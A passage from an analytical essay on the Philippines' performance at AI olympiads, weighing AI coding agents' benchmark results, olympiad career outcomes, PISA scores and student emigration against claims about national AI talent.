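| Iris | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 64.9% |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 70.7% |
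| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash, supervised by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash, supervised by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 | 76.0% |

The last two rows correspond to 53 and 57 tasks out of 75. Each result comes from one run, so part of the difference may be luck. The rise from 29% to 65% is much too large to be luck, and extra time does not explain it either, because ML-Master and Iris both had 12 hours.

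Elaborate systems like these may not be necessary. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave several agents the same language models, hardware and time. One was a plain coding agent. It runs as a single session in which the model can read files, write programs, run them and react to errors. With every leading model they tried, this agent matched or beat four specialised systems. Letting the model run its own code made by far the largest difference. A student with an ordinary coding assistant and a good graphics processor therefore has access to most of this ability.

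### Would the agents be fast enough?

A day or two per task is far more than the roughly two hours olympiad students have, although software can work on all of a session's tasks at once. The most useful figures on speed are in *ScienceFlow* (2026), whose agent had earned medals on 35 of the 75 tasks within four hours and on 54 by the end. These counts use the best of three runs, so a single run would probably have done worse.

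Olympiad tasks should also be closer to the easy end of MLE-bench, since students have to finish them in an afternoon. Iris, the agent from *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (2026), won medals on 80.3% of the easiest tasks, 64.0% of the middle group and 44.4% of the hardest. On the easiest tasks, the first complete solution from Chen and colleagues' agent, before any revision, was good enough for a medal 57.6% of the time.

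A Kaggle medal is usually harder to win than an IOAI medal, which half the contestants get. In its 48-hour run, Pro² Agent scored above the human median on 84% of the tasks but won medals on only 76%. If these results carried over to new problems, a good agent would probably win a medal at an AI olympiad.

### Old problems and known answers

The AI systems' results on these contests may not carry over fully, because the contests are old and the models may have seen the solutions. Many winning Kaggle entries are public, and language models learn from a large part of the public internet. *AIRA_2* (2026) raises the possibility that longer searches score higher only because the model has more chances to recall a known solution. *AgentGA* (2026) lists task descriptions, discussions of flaws in the data, and in some cases the complete code as material that may have leaked into training.

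This effect may also occur in programming. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on one task each from the 2022, 2024 and 2025 programming olympiads, and the model's scores fell as the tasks got newer. Solutions to older tasks have had more time to appear online. But the test used only three tasks, and the newer ones may have been harder for the model.

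Agents have another advantage on old contests. One of the 75 tasks, on detecting eye disease from photographs, dates from 2019, and an agent working in 2026 can start from pretrained models that didn't exist then. But people on Kaggle usually have weeks or months for a contest, so the human scores are higher than they would be after six hours. It is hard to tell which effect is larger. The missing results from the AI Models Track matter because that track avoids most of these problems, since its tasks were new and its time limit matched the students'.

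Agents also do less well on more open-ended work. In PostTrainBench, which Chen and colleagues used as a second test, an agent must train a raw language model to do better at subjects such as mathematics, programming or medical dialogue, and must find or create the training data itself. The best agent, running on Anthropic's Fable 5, averaged 41.8 points after ten hours, and GPT-5.6 averaged 36.2. Versions of the same raw models trained by their developers averaged 51.1.

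### Why full marks are possible in mathematics

In July 2026, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored full marks on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They were the first AI systems to do so, according to the Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يتفوق في أولمبياد الرياضيات الدولي لأول مرة* (2026).

No score at an AI olympiad means quite the same thing as full marks on a proof. To prove that the product of two consecutive whole numbers is even, it is enough to show that one of them must be even. That proof is complete, and no other proof can be more correct. But when a model sorts photographs of leaves with 94% accuracy, nobody knows whether 96% is possible. The best entry may earn 100 points, but only because the organisers set the top of the scale at that entry's result.

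A solver can also check a proof before handing it in. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) uses versions of the six 2026 problems that the company Axiom Math translated into a formal language. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, so an agent can discard failed attempts and keep one that passes. An agent training leaf models can only pick the one that looks best on the validation data, which may not be the best on the hidden test set.

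Agents lose a few points by choosing the wrong submission. Brilliantov and colleagues compared the submission each agent chose with the best one it had made. The chosen submission was on average 1.9 to 6.8 percentile points lower, depending on the method. Some of that gap is due to chance, and better judgement could not have avoided it.

### What a student's rank measures now

The organisers accept that students will have to adapt to more powerful models, but say that "AI models will never overshadow human capabilities, resilience and ingenuity". They present the track as a way for students to learn what AI can and cannot do, and keep its ranking separate from the students' ranking.

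If everyone sits in the same hall with the same computers and a short list of permitted websites, the student who finishes higher has probably understood the methods better, worked faster or chosen experiments more wisely, even if a program could beat them all. The Filipino students' four medals in Astana are therefore evidence of how they compare with the other contestants.

The word "never" is much harder to defend, because it is a prediction and the IOAI has published no results to support it. Agents already outscore most human entrants on most of the old Kaggle tasks, and the system with the record score used a lightweight model for all the programming.

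A high rank is also weaker evidence of a skill that employers will pay for. The organisers of an olympiad choose a problem worth solving, collect and label the data, and settle on a metric before the contest begins. Contestants then build the model that scores best, which coding agents now do well. An employer who can get a good model from an agent overnight has less reason to pay someone to build one quickly by hand. Employers still need people who notice when the labels are wrong or the metric rewards the wrong thing, but an olympiad tests these abilities only indirectly.

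A rank earned without AI is not direct evidence of how well a student works with it, though defenders of such contests could plausibly reply that nobody can supervise an agent without understanding what it does, and that contests are a good way to learn this. A contest in October 2025 came closer to measuring how well people work with AI. According to *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), 29 teams had ten days to solve data science problems with any AI tools they liked, and the organisers later scored AI systems working alone on the same scale. An olympiad could add a similar round and see whether the same students ranked highest.

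The more immediate difficulty for NEOAI is that its rule on AI assistants is unknown and most contestants worked online. In one of Brilliantov and colleagues' tests, on 14 Kaggle tasks, the plain coding agent with the language model GLM 5.2 beat an average of 66.5% of human entries. In a field of 224, that percentile would be about 75th place, in the equivalent bronze tier, where five of the twelve Filipinos finished. The comparison is rough because the agent had 24 hours per task and the fields were different. There is no evidence that any student relied on an agent, but for students from any country, an online rank in that range cannot by itself show what they can do unaided.

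## What such results say about a country's AI talent

Ateneo ended its June announcement, released on Asia Research News, by saying that the results "signal a strong emerging foothold for the Philippines in international AI education" and reflect the depth of the country's young talent. The third place is good evidence for this claim if it means that the Philippines has some very able students, but not if it means that its schools produce them widely or that they will go on to build the country's AI research and industry.

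### What olympiad scores predict

AI olympiads are too new for anyone to have followed their contestants' careers, since the first IOAI took place in 2024. The best substitute is research on the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) matched the names of all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000 to a database of doctorates in mathematics and to records of mathematical publications and citations up to 2015.

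About 22% of the contestants had earned a doctorate in mathematics. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point out of 42 was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted these outcomes better than points on the easy ones. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments to win the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

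The link is weaker in informatics, the programming olympiad and the one closest to AI. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) looked up the top 100 scorers at each of five science olympiads in 2000. In mathematics, 65% had earned doctorates, compared with 46% in informatics. Good programmers can find well-paid work without a doctorate, so counting doctorates probably misses some successful careers. Three members of OpenAI's founding team, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, had taken part in olympiads. But these examples aren't typical. Even among gold medallists in mathematics, only one in 56 has won a major science prize.

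One contest is also an imperfect measure of a student. Lee, Reizin and colleagues (2024), in *Trends on Returning Contestants and Geography at the International Olympiad in Informatics*, studied 1,038 students who competed more than once between 2011 and 2023. The students' results correlated strongly from one contest to the next (0.77 to 0.79), but about 35% of silver medallists rose to gold the next time and 20% fell to bronze.

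The Filipino students' ranking among themselves changed much more between contests, though Desuasido and Bustamante did well at both NEOAI and the IOAI. No one yet knows whether such results predict a career in AI as reliably as mathematics scores predict one in mathematics.

### National income and rank

A high olympiad rank may not be a sign of a country's wealth or the quality of its schools. The IOAI tells countries that are thinking of starting a national contest that "There is no correlation between country GDP and performance at Olympiads", citing Ali Sharifi's 2020 study of the programming olympiad and Victor Lilov's 2024 study of the chemistry olympiad.

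Neither study appears to be public, so outsiders cannot check the samples or methods. Sharifi is probably Ali Sharifi-Zarchi, a computer scientist whom the IOAI chose to chair its Scientific Committee, according to ANA's *Iranian Academic Selected as Chairman of IOAI’s Scientific Committee*. Lilov shares a name with a Bulgarian 12th-grader who won gold at the 2024 chemistry olympiad, according to BNR's *Bulgarian students win 4 medals at International Chemistry Olympiad* (2024). If these are the same people, both had close ties to olympiads, which is a reason to look for other evidence, though it does not make their findings wrong.

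Published research supports a milder version of the claim. Lee and colleagues compared countries' average results at the programming olympiad with the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. The correlation was 0.27, so the index accounts for about 7% of the differences between countries. The correlation with population was slightly higher, at 0.37. Together, the index and population explained 31% of the differences. When they added the share of each country's people who were active on Codeforces, a programming contest site, the figure rose to 60%. Countries where many people practise thus tend to do well, although success may also draw more people to the site.

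A country's income matters much more for whether it takes part than for how well its contestants score. In Agarwal and Gaule's data, contestants from low-income countries scored slightly higher than those from rich ones, but many poor countries sent nobody. High-income countries had about 15% of the world's population, 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists. The IOAI likewise reports that richer countries take part more often but do not rank higher.

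Economic conditions look more important by other measures. *Medal Factories* (Agarwal, Gaule and Lee, 2025) found that population and income together explained about half of the variation in country performance, in both science olympiads and Olympic sport. The rest could reflect differences in coaching or interest in contests, so a poorer country can still outperform a richer one.

*Country Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* examined 97 countries from 1993 to 2006. Population, resources, schooling and political system explained lasting differences in their results well, but did not predict when a country would improve or decline. A strong first year is therefore more likely to reflect a new selection and training programme than a change in the nation's schools.

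### What ordinary schools achieve

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) is a better measure of those schools because it tests a representative sample of 15-year-olds instead of the best volunteers. The table compares the Philippines with Romania, which finished ahead of it at NEOAI, and with the average for the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that runs PISA. The 2025 figures come from the OECD's *Executive Summary*.

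| PISA 2025 | Philippines | Romania | OECD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 373 | 425 | 482 |
| Reading | 367 | 413 | 461 |
| Mathematics | 371 | 419 | 463 |
| Computational problem solving | 434 | 442 | 500 |
| Top performers in at least one of science, reading and mathematics | 0.3% | 4.8% | 11.9% |
| Low performers in all three | 64.3% | 38.5% | 19.7% |
| Science gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students | 76 | 122 | 85 |

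Almost two-thirds of Filipino students fell below the basic level in science, reading and mathematics. Students below that level would struggle to follow a machine learning course, which needs algebra, probability and a lot of technical reading.

The Philippines' PISA scores have improved since 2022, though, by 17 points in science, 20 in reading and 16 in mathematics, while the OECD average fell in all three. Gregorio reports in *PH improve rank in int'l education assessment* that the country was third from the bottom in science in 2022 and ahead of 14 other education systems in 2025. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. took the gains as a sign that education reforms were working, according to Gita-Carlos in *PBBM hails PH's PISA gains, says education reforms bearing fruit*.

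Science scores rose by 36 points among advantaged students and by 10 among disadvantaged ones, so the gap grew by 26 points. No other system for which the OECD has both figures had a larger increase in the gap. This makes it harder to argue that talent is spreading through the school system, even as the average rises.

Filipino students' most encouraging result was in computational problem solving, a new part of the test that the OECD (2026) describes as applying knowledge to solve problems with digital tools. They scored more than 30 points above what their science results would predict, and trailed Romanian students by only 8 points, compared with 48 in mathematics. The country may therefore have more students who could learn to program than its other scores suggest. But their score of 434 is still well below the OECD average, and solving a problem on a computer is very different from training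 a model.

Government policy on AI in schools has so far had little visible connection with the olympiad team. The Department of Education opened an Education Center for AI Research in early 2025 to develop AI tools for teaching and for running schools, but using such tools doesn't teach students how a model works. Across PISA countries, students who often used AI did slightly better if they also had opportunities to develop AI literacy, and the OECD found that these opportunities were more common among advantaged students. A policy to widen the pool of contestants would have to reach ordinary public high schools, which none of the twelve attended.

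### Why a dozen can excel when the average is low

A large country can have a low average and still have thousands of strong students. About 1.8 million Filipino 15-year-olds attend school. If 0.3% are top performers, that is about 5,400 students, or between 4,500 and 6,300 allowing for rounding. Romania has about 160,000 15-year-olds in school, and 4.8% of them are top performers, or about 7,700 students. Romania's share is 16 times as large, but it has less than one and a half times as many top performers.

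Most PISA top performers are not ready for an olympiad, but NEOAI required only twelve students, equivalent to one in every 450 of the Philippines' top-performing 15-year-olds. IOAI PH could also choose from six school grades.

The twelve also have almost no effect on the national average. If each had scored 300 points more on PISA, the Philippine mean would have risen by 0.002 points. Conversely, a reform that brought a million struggling students up to the basic level might not change the country's place at the next olympiad.

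The third place and the PISA results do not contradict each other, but neither is a substitute for the other. "Depth" is the hardest part of Ateneo's claim to support. Eight of the twelve students finished in the top half at NEOAI, which is good evidence of depth within a selected group. National depth would mean that many more students, in many more schools, could have taken their places, but IOAI PH has not published the number of entrants or their scores.

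### Romania's medals

Romania shows that a country can keep producing olympiad medallists without a strong AI sector. All eight of its students won medals at the 2026 IOAI, and The Next Web's *Romania beat far richer nations at the AI Olympiad* (2026) puts the country fourth, ahead of the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany. Yet Romania spends well under 1% of its GDP on research and development, while the EU average is above 2%. The European Commission's latest assessment also notes low basic digital skills and persistent difficulty retaining graduates in information technology.

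National AI projects have stalled as well. The government shelved ION, an AI "adviser" it had launched with some publicity, and political turmoil threatens a proposed AI factory worth up to €8 billion. The students still won, because a team of eight does not need a large research budget or a stable investment climate.

The team's coordinator, Mihai Nan of the Politehnica University of Bucharest, acknowledged that Romania has much less computing power than the leading countries and attributed its advantage to dedicated teachers and a long-established olympiad system, although that article's headline credits the medals to "talent alone". Those are national institutions too, though they serve few students. PISA results suggest that Romania's schools work unevenly. Social background accounts for 21.7% of the variation in its science scores, compared with 11.6% on average in the OECD and 12.9%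 in the Philippines.

The comparison is limited because Romania has higher average scores and an olympiad tradition going back decades, while the Philippines has one year of AI results. *From Medals to Momentum* (Lee, 2025) found that 90% of the countries in the top third at the mathematics olympiad in the early 2000s were still there about 20 years later. Over the same period, the Philippines rose from the bottom third to the middle, as did 40% of the countries that started in the bottom third. That improvement in mathematics is better evidence of lasting progress than a single AI contest, though it also concerns only a few students a year.

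### Where the students may end up

Whether the Filipino students will build AI at home depends largely on what happens after school. Agarwal and Gaule compared mathematics olympiad contestants with the same scores from countries with different incomes. Those from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than those from rich countries. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics.

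Those figures, which appear most often in summaries, do not describe the Philippines. The researchers used the World Bank's 2000 classification, which put the country in the lower-middle-income group. The gap in publications was about 19% for that group and about 8% for upper-middle-income countries.

Agarwal and Gaule could not establish why the gap exists. Poorer countries tend to have weaker universities, and graduates there may need to earn money sooner. Some students may also have entered contests mainly to get into university, or trained so hard that their scores overstated their mathematical ability. Contestants who left mathematics may have done valuable work elsewhere, but when the researchers looked up the jobs of 2,272 medallists, they found no sign that those from poorer countries were more likely to work in other academic fields or in visible industry positions.

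Medallists who move abroad tend to produce much more research. *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) compared medallists with the same score, home country and contest year. Those who had moved to the United States were four to six times as productive as those who had stayed at home, and those who had moved to Britain were more than twice as productive.

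Part of this difference probably comes from the method. The researchers could find the current job and location of only 55% of the medallists and assumed that the rest had stayed in their home countries. People who publish are easier to find, so this assumption makes those who stayed look less productive. The most ambitious students may also be the most likely to leave, and an olympiad score doesn't measure ambition. Still, access to good departments and colleagues plausibly explains at least part of such a large gap.

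The same team surveyed 610 former contestants from 76 countries. Among those from developing countries, 66% wanted to study in the United States, but only 25% did. To measure how much cost affected their decisions, the survey also asked them to choose between an unfunded place at a university such as Cambridge or Stanford and a funded place at a lower-ranked one. The researchers concluded that money was a key barrier to studying abroad.

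For the Philippines, this means that what is best for a student conflicts with what Ateneo's claim implies. Lee found that in countries that had improved at the mathematics olympiad, later contestants were more likely to study abroad and to attend one of the world's top 100 universities. Better results may therefore come with more emigration.

But people who leave can still contribute. Two of the four people who wrote the study of the programming olympiad, Farrell Eldrian Wu and Filbert Ephraim Wu, are former Philippine olympians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Farrell Wu coached the Philippine programming team in 2024. The coaches of the 2025 mathematics team included people at MIT, the universities of Georgia and Utah, and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, according to Manila Bulletin's *Filipino students thankful for win at 66th International Mathematical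 Olympiad in Australia* (2025). They shared their expertise without moving home, although coaching a team does not establish a laboratory or a company in Manila.

### What olympiads are good for

The strongest reason to hold olympiads is that they find able students early, including some whose schools would have missed them. This matters most in poorer countries. *The Economics of Talent* (Finance & Development, 2025) notes that developing economies have roughly nine in ten of the world's young people, but most Nobel laureates in the sciences were born in the United States, Europe or Japan. Brazil's mathematics olympiad for public schools reaches about 18 million students a year, so it can search far more widely than a contest for students who already know the subject.

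Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang recommend using olympiad results more often to award scholarships. Agarwal and Gaule are affiliated with the Global Talent Fund, a charity that supports olympiad students, so they have an interest in the policy. Their evidence shows that medals identify people who are likely to succeed, but it cannot show how much of that success the contests cause, and they leave that question open.

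A national contest can also teach people who will never make the team. For the first round, the IOAI recommends a basic online test that more than 60% of participants pass, and it encourages them to look things up during the test. Organisers can use the results to see which schools need help with digital skills. Once a country has written the questions and training materials, teachers can reuse them at little extra cost. Successful contestants may encourage younger students at their schools to try, though a role model from a selective school may seem remote to a student at a crowded public one.

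Medals are a poor national target, however. Coaching twelve students costs far less than training thousands of teachers, so a government that judged its AI education by olympiad rank could raise its rank while leaving most classrooms unchanged. Better indicators would be the size of the first round, the number of regions and public schools in it, and its average score. IOAI PH presumably has most of these figures already, and publishing them each year would show whether AI skills were growing beyond the top few students.

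### Support after the contests

Most of the known support for the students since May has been for competing again. Government offices, companies and the IOAI backed the trip to Astana in August. Ateneo said in its release on AlphaGalileo that it, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi consider IOAI medals in admissions and scholarship decisions.

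A medal is useful evidence in an application, but the release does not mention a guaranteed place, scholarship or cash prize for any of the four medallists. It also refers only to IOAI medals. The eight NEOAI contestants who did not go to Astana have certificates, and Ateneo did not say whether universities would give those any weight. Two of the three universities are abroad, so the medals may help the students leave the Philippines as much as they help them stay.

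Agarwal and Gaule suggest scholarships for university and graduate study, active recruitment by leading universities, and stronger research departments in developing countries. Scholarships are the cheapest and quickest of these, but they may just pay for students to emigrate. Better departments at home would give graduates a reason to stay or return, and also benefit people who never entered an olympiad.

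It will take years to learn what paths the students take. Desuasido was in Grade 9 in May and should finish school in 2029. In the mathematics data, 90% of the contestants who eventually earned a doctorate did so within 13 years of their last olympiad. For the 2026 team, that would mean by 2039.
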